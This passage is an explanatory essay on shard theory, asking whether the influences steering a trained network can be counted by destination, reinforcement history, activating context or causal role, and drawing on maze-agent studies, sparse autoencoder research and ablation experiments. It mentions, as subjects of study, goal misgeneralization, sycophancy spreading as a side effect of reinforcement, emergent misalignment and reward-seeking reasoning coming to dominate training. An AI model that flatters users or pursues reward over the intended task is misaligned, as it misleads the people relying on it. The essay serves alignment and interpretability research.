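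Turner later cited the maze study as evidence that real systems develop multiple situational shards. The results show that context affects where the mouse goes, and that experimenters can weaken its pursuit of cheese without destroying its ability to navigate. This supports "multiple" if we classify shards by what they lead to. It doesn't support any particular number, because the number depends on whether we count destinations, channels or directions, and the study gives no reason to prefer one of these. The team acknowledged in their March 2023 post that they didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used any of the eleven channels. Without knowing this, it is hard to tell whether the channels reflect eleven computations or are eleven inputs to one computation.

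### Later work on similar agents

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the answer may vary between agents that perform almost the same task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) used similar mazes in which the cheese was usually in a corner but occasionally somewhere else. If the exceptions were rare enough, standard training could produce agents that went to the corner and ignored the cheese. The paper compared this with a method that keeps selecting mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the cheese therefore gets more mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Agents trained this way were more likely to go to the cheese, though not in every case. Learning to find cheese in mazes therefore need not produce a corner shard, if such shards exist.

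Some agents may also have an internal plan that combines their influences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. Researchers could read the agent's plan from its activations, and could edit those activations to make the agent form and carry out a worse plan. If the mouse had a plan like this, several influences could shape the plan while a single computation directed the mouse's movements. One could then count several shards, one for each influence, or a single shard for the plan.

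A more thorough intervention doesn't necessarily make shards easier to count. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a test similar to the replacement of the cheese-tracking channels, using a language model that moves around a grid. The experimenters replaced activations at every layer with ones from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place. This always changed the model's chosen action. In 144 control cases where the best action should have stayed the same, the action never changed. These results are much cleaner than the 40% and 11% from the maze study, but replacing activations at every layer doesn't show which parts of the network were responsible.

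Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to giving a number. They trained agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 possible pairs. With one score per object for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often, and were right for about 90% of held-out pairs. As with the invented cheese agent, behaviour alone can't show whether a single ranking of objects or many shards produced these scores.

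Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training, using a small set of hidden variables that change as training proceeds. The model worked well with ten variables and equally well with eight. However, the variables are fixed only up to rotation, so replacing them with suitable mixtures of themselves gives the same predictions. Similarly, two numbers give a position on a flat map, whether they measure distance north and east or north-east and south-east. The number of variables could therefore be a real feature of how these agents' preferences develop, even though no particular set of eight is privileged. Brown and Young inferred the variables from behaviour across 298 agents, so they haven't shown that any one network contains eight corresponding parts.

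## Can reinforcement history tell shards apart?

Destinations, channels and directions are all features of the finished network. Pope and Turner instead define shards by training history, so computations belong to one shard if similar reinforcement events produced them. During the mouse's training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so every reward for reaching the cheese was also a reward for going to the top right. The two tendencies therefore have almost the same history and count as a single shard by this criterion, although experimenters could later weaken the mouse's pursuit of cheese without stopping it from heading for the corner.

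Turner accepts a similar result for people. In his account, a person's family-shard is an abstraction over a mixture of subshards, most of which don't steer towards the same kind of future. For example, one subshard might lead someone to phone their mother on Sundays, another might make them change the subject when their brother brings up politics, and a third might discourage them from taking a job abroad. These subshards have different triggers and effects, but they may all have grown out of similar rewarding experiences with relatives.

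This fits the definition, which doesn't require a shard to have a single aim. But it makes the family-shard less informative than its name suggests. To predict whether someone will take the job abroad, we would need to know about the particular subshards, and the family-shard may be only a convenient summary of them. Whether a shared history makes it more than that depends largely on what "similar" means.

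### When are two events similar?

A reinforcement event changes a network's weights, so one natural way to compare two events is to compare the changes they cause. The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose training adjusts only two weights, and three events change them as follows:

- juice from a pouch: (1, 0)
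- milk from a parent: (0.8, 0.6)
- a parent's smile: (0, 1)

The cosine is 0.8 for juice and milk, 0.6 for milk and the smile, and 0 for juice and the smile. The number of shards depends on how high a cosine has to be to count as similar.

| Threshold | Similar pairs | Shards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | Three |
| 0.7 | Juice and milk | Two |
| 0.5 | Juice and milk, milk and smile | No consistent grouping |

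At a threshold of 0.5, milk belongs with both juice and the smile, but juice and the smile don't belong together. These pairwise matches alone can't sort the events into separate groups. One clustering method would put all three in one shard because a chain of similar pairs connects them. Another would require every pair in a group to match, so it would have to separate milk from either juice or the smile. A third would let milk belong to two overlapping shards.

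Updates from real events might form tight clusters with wide gaps between them. Almost any threshold and any sensible method would then give the same answer, which would be good evidence for a privileged division. The example shows only that similarity alone does not guarantee such clusters.

The measure itself also involves a choice. Many networks contain neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Doubling every weight into such a neuron and halving every weight out of it doesn't change the network's behaviour, but it does affect learning, because the gradients for the incoming weights halve and those for the outgoing weights double.

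Suppose the first number in each update belongs to an incoming weight and the second to an outgoing one. After the rescaling, the same three events produce the updates (0.5, 0), (0.4, 1.2) and (0, 2). The cosine between juice and milk falls from 0.8 to 0.32, while the cosine between milk and the smile rises from 0.6 to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.7, milk is now grouped with the smile instead of the juice, although the two networks behaved identically before the events.

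Comparing how updates change action probabilities wouldn't avoid this problem, because after the rescaling the same event also changes the network's behaviour differently. It would also group events by their effects on behaviour, so the criterion would start to look more like one based on causal role than one based on history.

### Learning shards from weight updates

Jacob Drori's 2025 proposal for extracting shards automatically is an attempt to apply the historical criterion. Drori treats computations as directions in the space of a network's weights, as do some methods for splitting weights into components. He represents each reinforcement event by the weight update it causes. Shards are then patterns that recur across many updates, which he suggests finding with a sparse autoencoder.

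A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an update and gives a score to each item in a large dictionary, with most scores at zero. The decoder multiplies each item by its score and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts until the sum is close to the original update. Drori's scheme treats each dictionary item, which is a direction in weight space, as a shard. The events behind a shard are the ones whose updates give it a score above zero.

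An event can therefore contribute to several shards, which suits the milk example. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce all three updates, since

(0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1)

This gives two shards, and milk contributes to both. But an autoencoder with a dictionary of three items could store each update separately and describe milk with one item instead of two, which is sparser. Whether there are two shards or three depends on the analyst's choice of dictionary size and of how heavily training penalises the use of extra items.

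Drori foresees three practical obstacles. Storing enough updates takes a lot of memory, the autoencoder may have too many parameters to train, and updates may not be sums of a small number of directions (he has in mind roughly 100 per update). For a language model with 7 billion weights, 10,000 updates would fill about 140 terabytes at two bytes per number, and a dictionary of 1,000 directions would contain 7 trillion numbers. Drori suggests looking at only some of the weights, training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning so that it needs only the latest updates, and compressing the dictionary.

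He offered the idea for others to try and reported no results. The maze-solving network would be easier to start with. It has 3.5 million weights, so storing 10,000 updates at four bytes per number would take about 140 gigabytes.

Replacing events with updates also changes what the criterion means. A gradient depends on the current weights, so the same event can cause different updates at different times. A baby's first sip of juice might mainly strengthen grabbing, while a later one might strengthen planning a trip to the fridge. Rewarding and punishing the same action produce opposite updates, even though both concern the same computation. A standard sparse autoencoder can't give negative scores, so it would need separate items for "more grabbing" and "less grabbing". Most training methods also average many episodes into each update, so a single update may combine quite different events.

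### How much of a network reinforcement changes

Drori's third obstacle may not matter, and he cites evidence that reinforcement learning alters relatively little of a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven training algorithms, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

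The figures depend partly on how precisely the models store their weights. The bfloat16 format they use keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase a much smaller change. Some of the "unchanged" weights may therefore have moved slightly during training.

Another experiment suggests that such small movements matter little. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start but updated only the weights that had changed originally. The new models did at least as well as the originals on every test, and 90% to 94% of their weights matched. All the weights matched when the researchers ignored differences of up to 0.0001.

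Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share of weights that training changes depends mainly on how closely the training data resembles what the model already produces. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers left about 91% of weights unchanged in one case, while training on preferences between unfamiliar answers, which they count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged. A small set of changed weights is therefore not unique to reinforcement.

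It isn't strong evidence for Drori's shards either. Mukherjee and colleagues mostly measured the total change over a whole training run, whereas Drori's method requires individual updates to be sums of a few recurring directions. Changing 20% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model still changes 1.4 billion of them. The changes were also spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and in the four models tested they had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe a change exactly, so a few directions can't describe these changes exactly.

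A few directions could still account for most of the effect of training, because even the smallest direction adds as much to the rank as the largest. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites research by Cai and colleagues in which the largest directions of change accounted for almost all of the improvement in reasoning. This suggests that what training did can be described compactly, but the description might be too compact to separate shards if rewards for many different tasks change the model in much the same direction.

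### The same weights with a different past

An exact handmade copy of a trained network has no shards by Pope and Turner's definition. The definition can also assign different shards to two trained networks with identical weights. Suppose each network has a computation that makes it reach for bright objects, but rewards for juice built that computation in one and rewards for toys built it in the other. The first then has a juice-shard and the second has a toy-shard, although no experiment on them could reveal which was which, since both would respond identically to ablation and to the same further training.

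Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about biological functions. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On historical accounts, this is because pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. Justin Garson, for example, defines a trait's function as an activity that led to the trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population. If an exact duplicate of a heart formed by chance, it would pump blood just as well, but on these accounts it would have no function at first.

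Some philosophers use functions of this kind to settle which computation a physical system performs. Oron Shagrir's example is a circuit with two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low, the circuit computes "and", because the output is high only when both inputs are. If we group medium with high, it computes "or". Both descriptions are compatible with the circuit's physics.

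A similar mechanism in hypothetical plankton responds to light. If the mechanism evolved because swimming up in bright light led to food, that history supports interpreting it as "and". If it evolved because moving away in any light helped the plankton avoid competitors, the history supports "or". Defenders of this view accept that two physically identical plankton could perform different computations because of their different pasts.

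A shard theorist could accept the same conclusion about the two networks, since identical things can have different histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery because of who printed it. But the difference in history doesn't help a developer predict what a shard in either network will do.

The view about plankton also limits history to settling what facts about the system itself leave open. For shards, this would mean finding the subshards by experiment, then using history to decide which ones belong together. This is a more promising use of the criterion, because ablation alone couldn't show which of the 115,975 possible groupings of ten subshards is right. Engineers also have an advantage over biologists, since they can record every update as it happens.

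But they usually can't recover that record from the finished network. In one training run that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, about 8% of the weights received updates that later cancelled out, so their final values show no trace of their reinforcement history.

Reinforcement history can be useful evidence even if it doesn't define a shard. Brown and Young studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks to predict how agents would behave in unfamiliar environments from what the agents had learned earlier. This can work because training determines the weights. Someone who could read the weights perfectly would learn nothing further about the agent's behaviour from its history.

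### Circuits that predate reinforcement

Language models raise a different difficulty because their developers first train them to predict text and only later use reinforcement learning. Many researchers suspect that the second stage mostly strengthens or weakens circuits that already exist. If a model learned flattery during text prediction, and rewards later made it flatter people more often, it isn't clear that the flattery circuit results from reinforcement.

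One reply is to count each prediction as a reinforcement event. Learning to predict text raises the probability of the word that actually came next, and the update has the same form as the reinforcement rule with a reward of 1 for choosing that word. The flattery circuit would then have a reinforcement history. But this history could include predictions from novels, emails and political speeches, so we would again have to decide which events are similar, this time among far more of them.

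Another reply is to call the circuit a shard only once rewards have strengthened it. Whether a large existing circuit counts as a shard could then depend on one small reward that barely changed it. Similarly, if reinforcement strengthens a flattery circuit, the direction learned by Drori's method describes the change and may leave out most of the circuit.

Some evidence suggests that the existing network influences which weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap also exceeded chance when they changed the training data. Different reinforcement histories may therefore alter many of the same weights, although this doesn't show that they strengthen the same computations.

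### One update, many computations

A single reward for drinking juice may strengthen a random twitch along with grabbing and crying. If being reinforced together once were enough to make computations part of the same shard, the twitch would belong to the juice-shard.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study this kind of side effect in language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. For a trait that can be scored from a prompt and a response, they derive the change in its average level T over one update:

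ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the response's score for the trait, and ω is its new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high-scoring responses tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 1.2 and those of all other responses by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of agreeable responses rises from 50% to 60%. The rise is the same whether the reward was for agreement or for something that often accompanies it.

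The result is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Soubki and colleagues first tested it in a simple simulation where a trait was correlated with answer quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model, and the equation closely matched how this changed during training. They propose hitchhiking as one possible cause of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to much broader bad behaviour.

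A defender of the historical criterion can reply, in line with Udell's view of random jitters, that an occasional accidental reward isn't enough to tie a computation to a shard. Over a long enough training run, computations that belong together should gain and lose strength together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) takes this approach to circuits in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, with the summary "circuits live together, die together", and asks how to find things that training selects together.

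This reply works only if training separates the computations. It handles the twitch but not the mouse, because the cheese and the top-right corner occurred together throughout training. The tendencies to go to the cheese and to go to the corner share a history because of where the designers put the cheese. If they had put it in random places, the two tendencies would have had different histories, assuming a tendency to go to the corner had developed at all.

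Using reinforcement history to draw the boundaries is also circular. To say that 50 rewards strengthened one computation, we need to know what counts as that computation, and all 50 updates probably changed weights that other computations also use. CarolusRenniusVitellius began by treating circuits as units that compete to survive training, but came to think that the real source of confusion was how to define those units. History may help us group computations we have already identified, but it is much less useful for identifying them.

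### Are traits found or chosen?

Researchers can study how training changes a model without settling what its shards are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. The researchers verified the framework across different models and training pipelines.

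*Physics of RL* addresses the same question with a toy model in which patterns of reasoning grow if they correlate with high reward. Reward-seeking, or reasoning aimed at getting reward, can start out rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

Reward-seeking is an awkward case for Pope and Turner's definition. A reward-seeking computation that spreads because it helps with coding, mathematics and customer service is strengthened by very different events. If the events that strengthen a shard must be similar, we have to divide this one computation into several shards. If we count these events as similar because they all involve reward, we would also have to put juice, toys and smiles into one shard.

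Traits avoid this difficulty because they don't need a single history, but researchers have to specify them. Soubki and colleagues define a trait by a scoring function, and their equation holds for any such function, whether it scores "agrees with the user", "agrees with the user about arithmetic" or an arbitrary mixture of agreement and long sentences. The equation's success is therefore no reason to think that any of these traits is a natural part of the model. In *Physics of RL*, the modeller decides which patterns to include and how common they are at the start.

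Apollo Research likewise starts with traits and asks why their rates change, so a researcher has to decide what counts as an instance of a trait before measuring its rate. The measured change is still a fact about training. A researcher who chooses to track flattery can discover that it is spreading, just as a biologist who measures tail length can discover that tails are getting longer. Neither discovery shows that the trait corresponds to a separate part of the model or the animal.

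For some purposes, a chosen vocabulary may be enough. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence a model's actions and may be active only in some contexts. A cognitive pattern is similar to a shard but doesn't require a shared history. Betley thinks a vocabulary that matches training dynamics could improve alignment research, and judges it by whether it helps people understand, predict and align models. By that standard, two researchers with different aims could reasonably divide the same model into different patterns.

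## Can the contexts that activate shards tell them apart?

The second criterion in Pope and Turner's definition groups computations by the contexts that activate them. Applying it doesn't require a record of training, since it should be enough to run the finished network on many inputs and see which computations become active on each.

Pope and Turner use "context" to mean the internal inputs that reach a circuit, not the external scene. The community wiki entry, *Shard Theory*, likewise describes a reinforced shard as more likely to trigger again when it receives similar "cognitive inputs". A child may be in the same kitchen with or without thinking about the sweets in the cupboard, but only the thought supplies an input that could activate a sweet-shard.

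Researchers therefore have to identify the contexts inside the network, which raises the individuation problem again, this time for contexts. Before they can ask whether the same context activates two circuits, they have to decide whether seeing a sweet and merely thinking of one are two internal inputs or two versions of the same input.

### A sweet, seen or imagined

Suppose a network modelled on this child contains a computation that favours plans for getting sweets, with activation

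s = max(0, 2V + T + H − 1)

V is 1 if a sweet is visible, T is 1 if the child is only thinking of one, and H is the child's hunger, from 0 to 1.

| | Not hungry | Very hungry |
|---|---|---|
| No sweet in sight or in mind | 0 | 0 |
| Sweet merely thought of | 0 | 1 |
| Sweet visible | 1 | 2 |

Activation comes in degrees, so a context has a boundary only if we choose a threshold. If anything above zero counts as active, a thought of a sweet activates the computation as soon as the child is slightly hungry. With a threshold of 0.5, the same thought activates it only if the child's hunger is above half its maximum. With a threshold of 1.5, only a visible sweet can activate it. Zero is probably the natural threshold for this formula, but many networks use smooth functions that rarely output exactly zero, and an activation of 0.01 may be too weak to affect any decision.

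Contexts also nest. Every case of a hungry child seeing a sweet is also a case of a child seeing a sweet, so we can always cut a narrow shard out of a broad one. If C is any set of internal states x, then

s(x) = s(x)·[x is in C] + s(x)·[x is not in C]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The two parts are never active together, so they have different contexts and count as two shards, however arbitrary C is. We could also divide the same computation into overlapping parts: a habit that contributes 1 whenever a sweet is visible, and a drive that contributes H whenever the child sees or thinks of a sweet. These add up to s at every level of hunger.

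One could reply that we may divide a shard according to whether x is in C only if the network itself computes this. That requirement is sensible, but to apply it we need to know about the network's mechanism as well as when the shard is active.

The opposite problem arises when the same context activates influences with different aims. The sight of a sweet might activate one computation that favours grabbing it and another that favours asking a parent first. If the two are always active together, we would count them as a single shard if we went by context alone.

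### Dictionaries of contexts

Drori wanted to apply a sparse autoencoder to weight updates, but researchers usually apply these tools to activations, the numbers a layer produces as it processes an input. Since most scores are zero for any given input, each dictionary item is active in only some contexts. To find out what an item responds to, researchers read the passages that give it the highest scores. The autoencoder also supplies a threshold. A common version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores (64, say) and sets the rest to zero. An older version uses an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the scores during training.

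This makes sparse autoencoders the closest existing tool for sorting a network's internals by activating context. The items in an autoencoder's dictionary are not shards, since an item that is active on French text might represent the language without making any decision more likely. But the criterion lacks a reliable list of internal contexts, and a dictionary might provide one if its items did not depend too much on the details of its training.

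The items in a dictionary do depend on its size. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow items often replace one broad item, which is known as feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from earlier research. One item responded to base64, a way of writing data as text, and in a larger dictionary it became three, for letters, digits and encoded characters. In the same way, "sweet" might become "visible sweet" and "imagined sweet". The narrow contexts nest inside the broad one, and neither dictionary is obviously wrong.

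Feature absorption is related to splitting but is more of a problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an item in a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It was inactive on "short", where an item specific to that word was active instead and supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general item would have. Ablating the "short" item made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

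The model therefore represented "short" as starting with S, and the gap was in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues attribute such gaps to training the autoencoder to keep few items active. If one feature occurs only alongside another, the autoencoder can use one item that combines them instead of a separate item for each. They confirmed this with synthetic data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, a four-item dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the item for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower feature was present.

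They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. An analyst who trusted such a dictionary might conclude that a child's "sweet" context excludes chocolate, when the dictionary just lists chocolate separately. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, cite splitting and absorption among their reasons for dividing up a network's weights instead.

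### Larger dictionaries, different items

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives a "canonical" list, one that is unique, complete and made of items that do not break down further. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, and used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, called stitching, moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item carried new information if adding it made the smaller dictionary's reconstructions more accurate, and if it made them worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information. In the dictionary with 1,536 items, 657 had no close match among the 768 items of the smallest dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

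New items show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a canonical list could still exist and be too long to fit in them. Some items in larger dictionaries are harder to reconcile with such a list, because they resembled several items in a smaller dictionary, as if they combined them. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain how this can happen. A dictionary with one item for each of three colours and three shapes has six items, and two are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one item for each of the nine combinations needs only one active item, so training for sparsity can favour it even though it splits "blue" across three items.

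To look for combinations, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 items of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It described each item using about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". An item for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, words beginning with a capital E and a few others. In a test on 1,000 items, a language model saw descriptions of an item's meta-latents and had to choose the item from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

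These breakdowns are partial, since the meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the items. They also don't show that the network assembles "Einstein" from these ingredients. A network could have a single context for Einstein whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germans because it is useful to treat these contexts similarly. Still, increasing the dictionary's size clearly didn't produce indivisible items. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size that suits the task and say they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

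### Same data, different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries of the same size on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting values. Size therefore can't explain the differences between the dictionaries in each pair.

They then paired the items of the two dictionaries to maximize their total similarity, once using the directions that detect each item and once using the directions each item adds to the reconstruction. An item counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of such items was 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 items trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B.

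Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, each from a different seed, about 35% of the items in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these items were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the item matched to it in another dictionary was almost unrelated. A researcher who had trained only one dictionary would have no reason to suspect that this context was less likely than the others to be found again with a different seed.

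Agreement depended on the method as well as the model. It fell as dictionaries grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

### Why instability may be the tool's fault

The network stayed the same in all of these experiments, so we can learn something about the autoencoders from their disagreements, but it is less clear what we can learn about the network. Paulo and Belrose point out that the training problem has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Autoencoders could disagree because some of them failed to find the better solutions, or because the solutions are equally good, in which case there may have been no single answer to find.

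Recent research adds support for the optimistic reading. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items and a different seed. About 52% of items were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable items damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable items to allow for how rarely those are active.

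They also ran the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no items were stable in that copy, but automatic descriptions of the items could still look convincing. Stability therefore seems to reflect something GPT-2 learned, but being easy to describe doesn't seem to.

Better methods also make dictionaries more stable across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues achieved this with almost no loss of accuracy by pooling items from several runs and keeping the ones that reappeared most often. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tie the direction that detects each item to the direction it adds, and their dictionaries agree more across seeds. They also warn that agreement can be spurious. In their view, the archetypal autoencoder, an earlier method, looked stable only because every run started from the same clusters of data.

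The strongest support comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's activations are exact sums of a few "atomic" features at a time, drawn from a long list, and that the features occur in every combination with freely varying strengths. They prove that the list is then unique, in the sense that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active items, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. A list of the nine coloured shapes can't describe the activations exactly with one item at a time, because a single "blue square" item can reproduce only one ratio of blueness to squareness.

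A second theorem predicts that even dictionaries too small for the whole list will recover its most common features if the limit on active items is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 items had a match in each of the five larger ones. Comparing items by when they were active, which is closer to the criterion at issue here, gave figures of 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

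The theory also predicts that broad items lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues found cases of this, including an item for text beginning with "a". The temporary loss no longer occurred when they let smaller dictionaries use as many active items as the largest. Some of the splitting that seemed to show there is no right granularity may therefore come from too strict a limit on active items.

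One of their results is especially relevant to shards. Suppose every chocolate is a sweet, and let z_s and z_c be the strengths of "sweet" and "chocolate", with directions a_s and a_c. For any λ of at least zero,

z_s a_s + z_c a_c = (z_s + λz_c) a_s + z_c (a_c − λa_s)

This is the same operation as adding g to one shard and subtracting it from another. The directions and strengths can change, but each item stays active on the same inputs as before, because "sweet" was already active whenever "chocolate" was. So when features nest, the contexts can be better defined than the influences attached to them.

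### Why there may be no right granularity

All this depends on atomic features existing, which Peng and colleagues assume and then test indirectly. The best argument against atomic features comes from concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as temperatures, colours and days of the week along smooth curves and surfaces, or manifolds. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output also changed gradually, so the shape of the representation affects what the model does.

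A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a curve with overlapping patches. When the curve represented calendar years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Since many sets of patches can cover the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues expect different runs to find "different but equally valid decompositions". Even a perfect search wouldn't make the runs agree, because there is no correct number of patches.

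Hunger is presumably like this. One dictionary might divide it into "peckish" and "starving", and another might add "hungry" between them or put the boundary elsewhere. If a sweet-shard responds to hunger smoothly, as the formula above does, there is no correct number of hunger contexts, because the count depends on how we choose to divide hunger.

The unstable items in GPT-2 fit this picture in one respect. Individually they rarely reappear, but together they span much the same region of activation space in every run. The dictionaries therefore seem to use different axes for the same space, as with the hidden variables in Brown and Young's model. Longer training didn't remove the unstable items, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

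But a shared region may still have natural parts. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders usually recovered the other 80 and found the plane, but not the individual features within it, even though the data had been built from them. A further analysis recovered some of the 20 by grouping examples in which only one unstable item was active.

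Instability across seeds is therefore weak evidence that networks lack privileged contexts. For common, distinct features, most developments since 2025 point to a fault in the tool. The objection is stronger for continuous quantities, where it doesn't depend on instability, because even dictionaries that agreed perfectly might divide a quantity into the same patches only because they share a method. In response, Bhalla and colleagues propose treating the whole manifold as the unit of analysis. On that view, "hunger" could be a real part of the network while "peckish" was only a convenient division of it, and a shard's context would be a region of the manifold with no built-in boundaries.

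Peng and colleagues note that nobody can disentangle features that always occur together. The child's two responses to a visible sweet, grabbing it and asking permission, might be such a pair. If so, even a perfect dictionary of features would not separate them, though they can be distinguished by the actions that follow.

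## Can causal role tell shards apart?

By the criterion of causal role, a shard is whatever makes a distinct difference to an agent's decisions when someone changes or removes it. For example, a child's tendencies to grab a sweet and to ask a parent for one may always activate together, but an experimenter could tell them apart by switching one off. The criterion requires experiments on the network itself, but not a record of training or a list of internal contexts.

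Ablation is the simplest such experiment, but a network with a part missing may enter a state it never reaches in normal use. Activation patching reduces this risk by giving the part an activation it has on some other input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. In the baby's case, one run would use a scene with juice and another the same scene without it. In the third, the experimenter repeats one of these runs but copies in one part's activation from the other. Copying from the scene without juice tests whether the part is necessary for reaching, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the cheese-tracking channels.

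Zeroing a part and giving it values from another input can lead to different conclusions about what the part does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's logit margin for the correct answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons have nearly the same activation for every question, so they don't seem to carry information about any particular city, even though the model relies on them being active. Someone who used only zeroing could easily conclude that they store facts about a specific city, such as Paris.

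### When effects don't add up

Suppose two circuits, A and B, can each make the baby reach for juice. As long as at least one works, reaching has a logit advantage of 4 over doing nothing, so the baby reaches with probability 0.98. Removing either circuit alone changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both lowers the probability to 0.50. An experimenter would therefore find no shard by removing one circuit at a time, but would find one by removing both together.

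Now suppose the baby reaches only if both circuits work, perhaps because A locates the pouch and B plans the movement. Removing either circuit then does as much damage as removing both. Each appears responsible for the whole advantage of 4, so the two effects add up to 8, twice the actual advantage.

| Circuits working | Either is enough | Both are needed | Effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
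| A only | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each circuit has a definite share only in the last column, where A contributes 3 and B contributes 1 whichever the experimenter removes first. All three columns fit the formula

d = aA + bB + cAB

where d is the logit advantage, and A and B are 1 if the circuit is working and 0 if not. When either circuit is enough, a and b are 4 and c is −4. When both are needed, a and b are 0 and c is 4. The term with c belongs to the two circuits jointly, and the measurements don't say how to divide it between them.

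One could adopt a further rule, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each circuit adds over every possible order of adding them. A and B then get 2 each, both when either circuit is enough and when both are needed. The shares are now definite, but they no longer show whether the baby could manage without one of the circuits.
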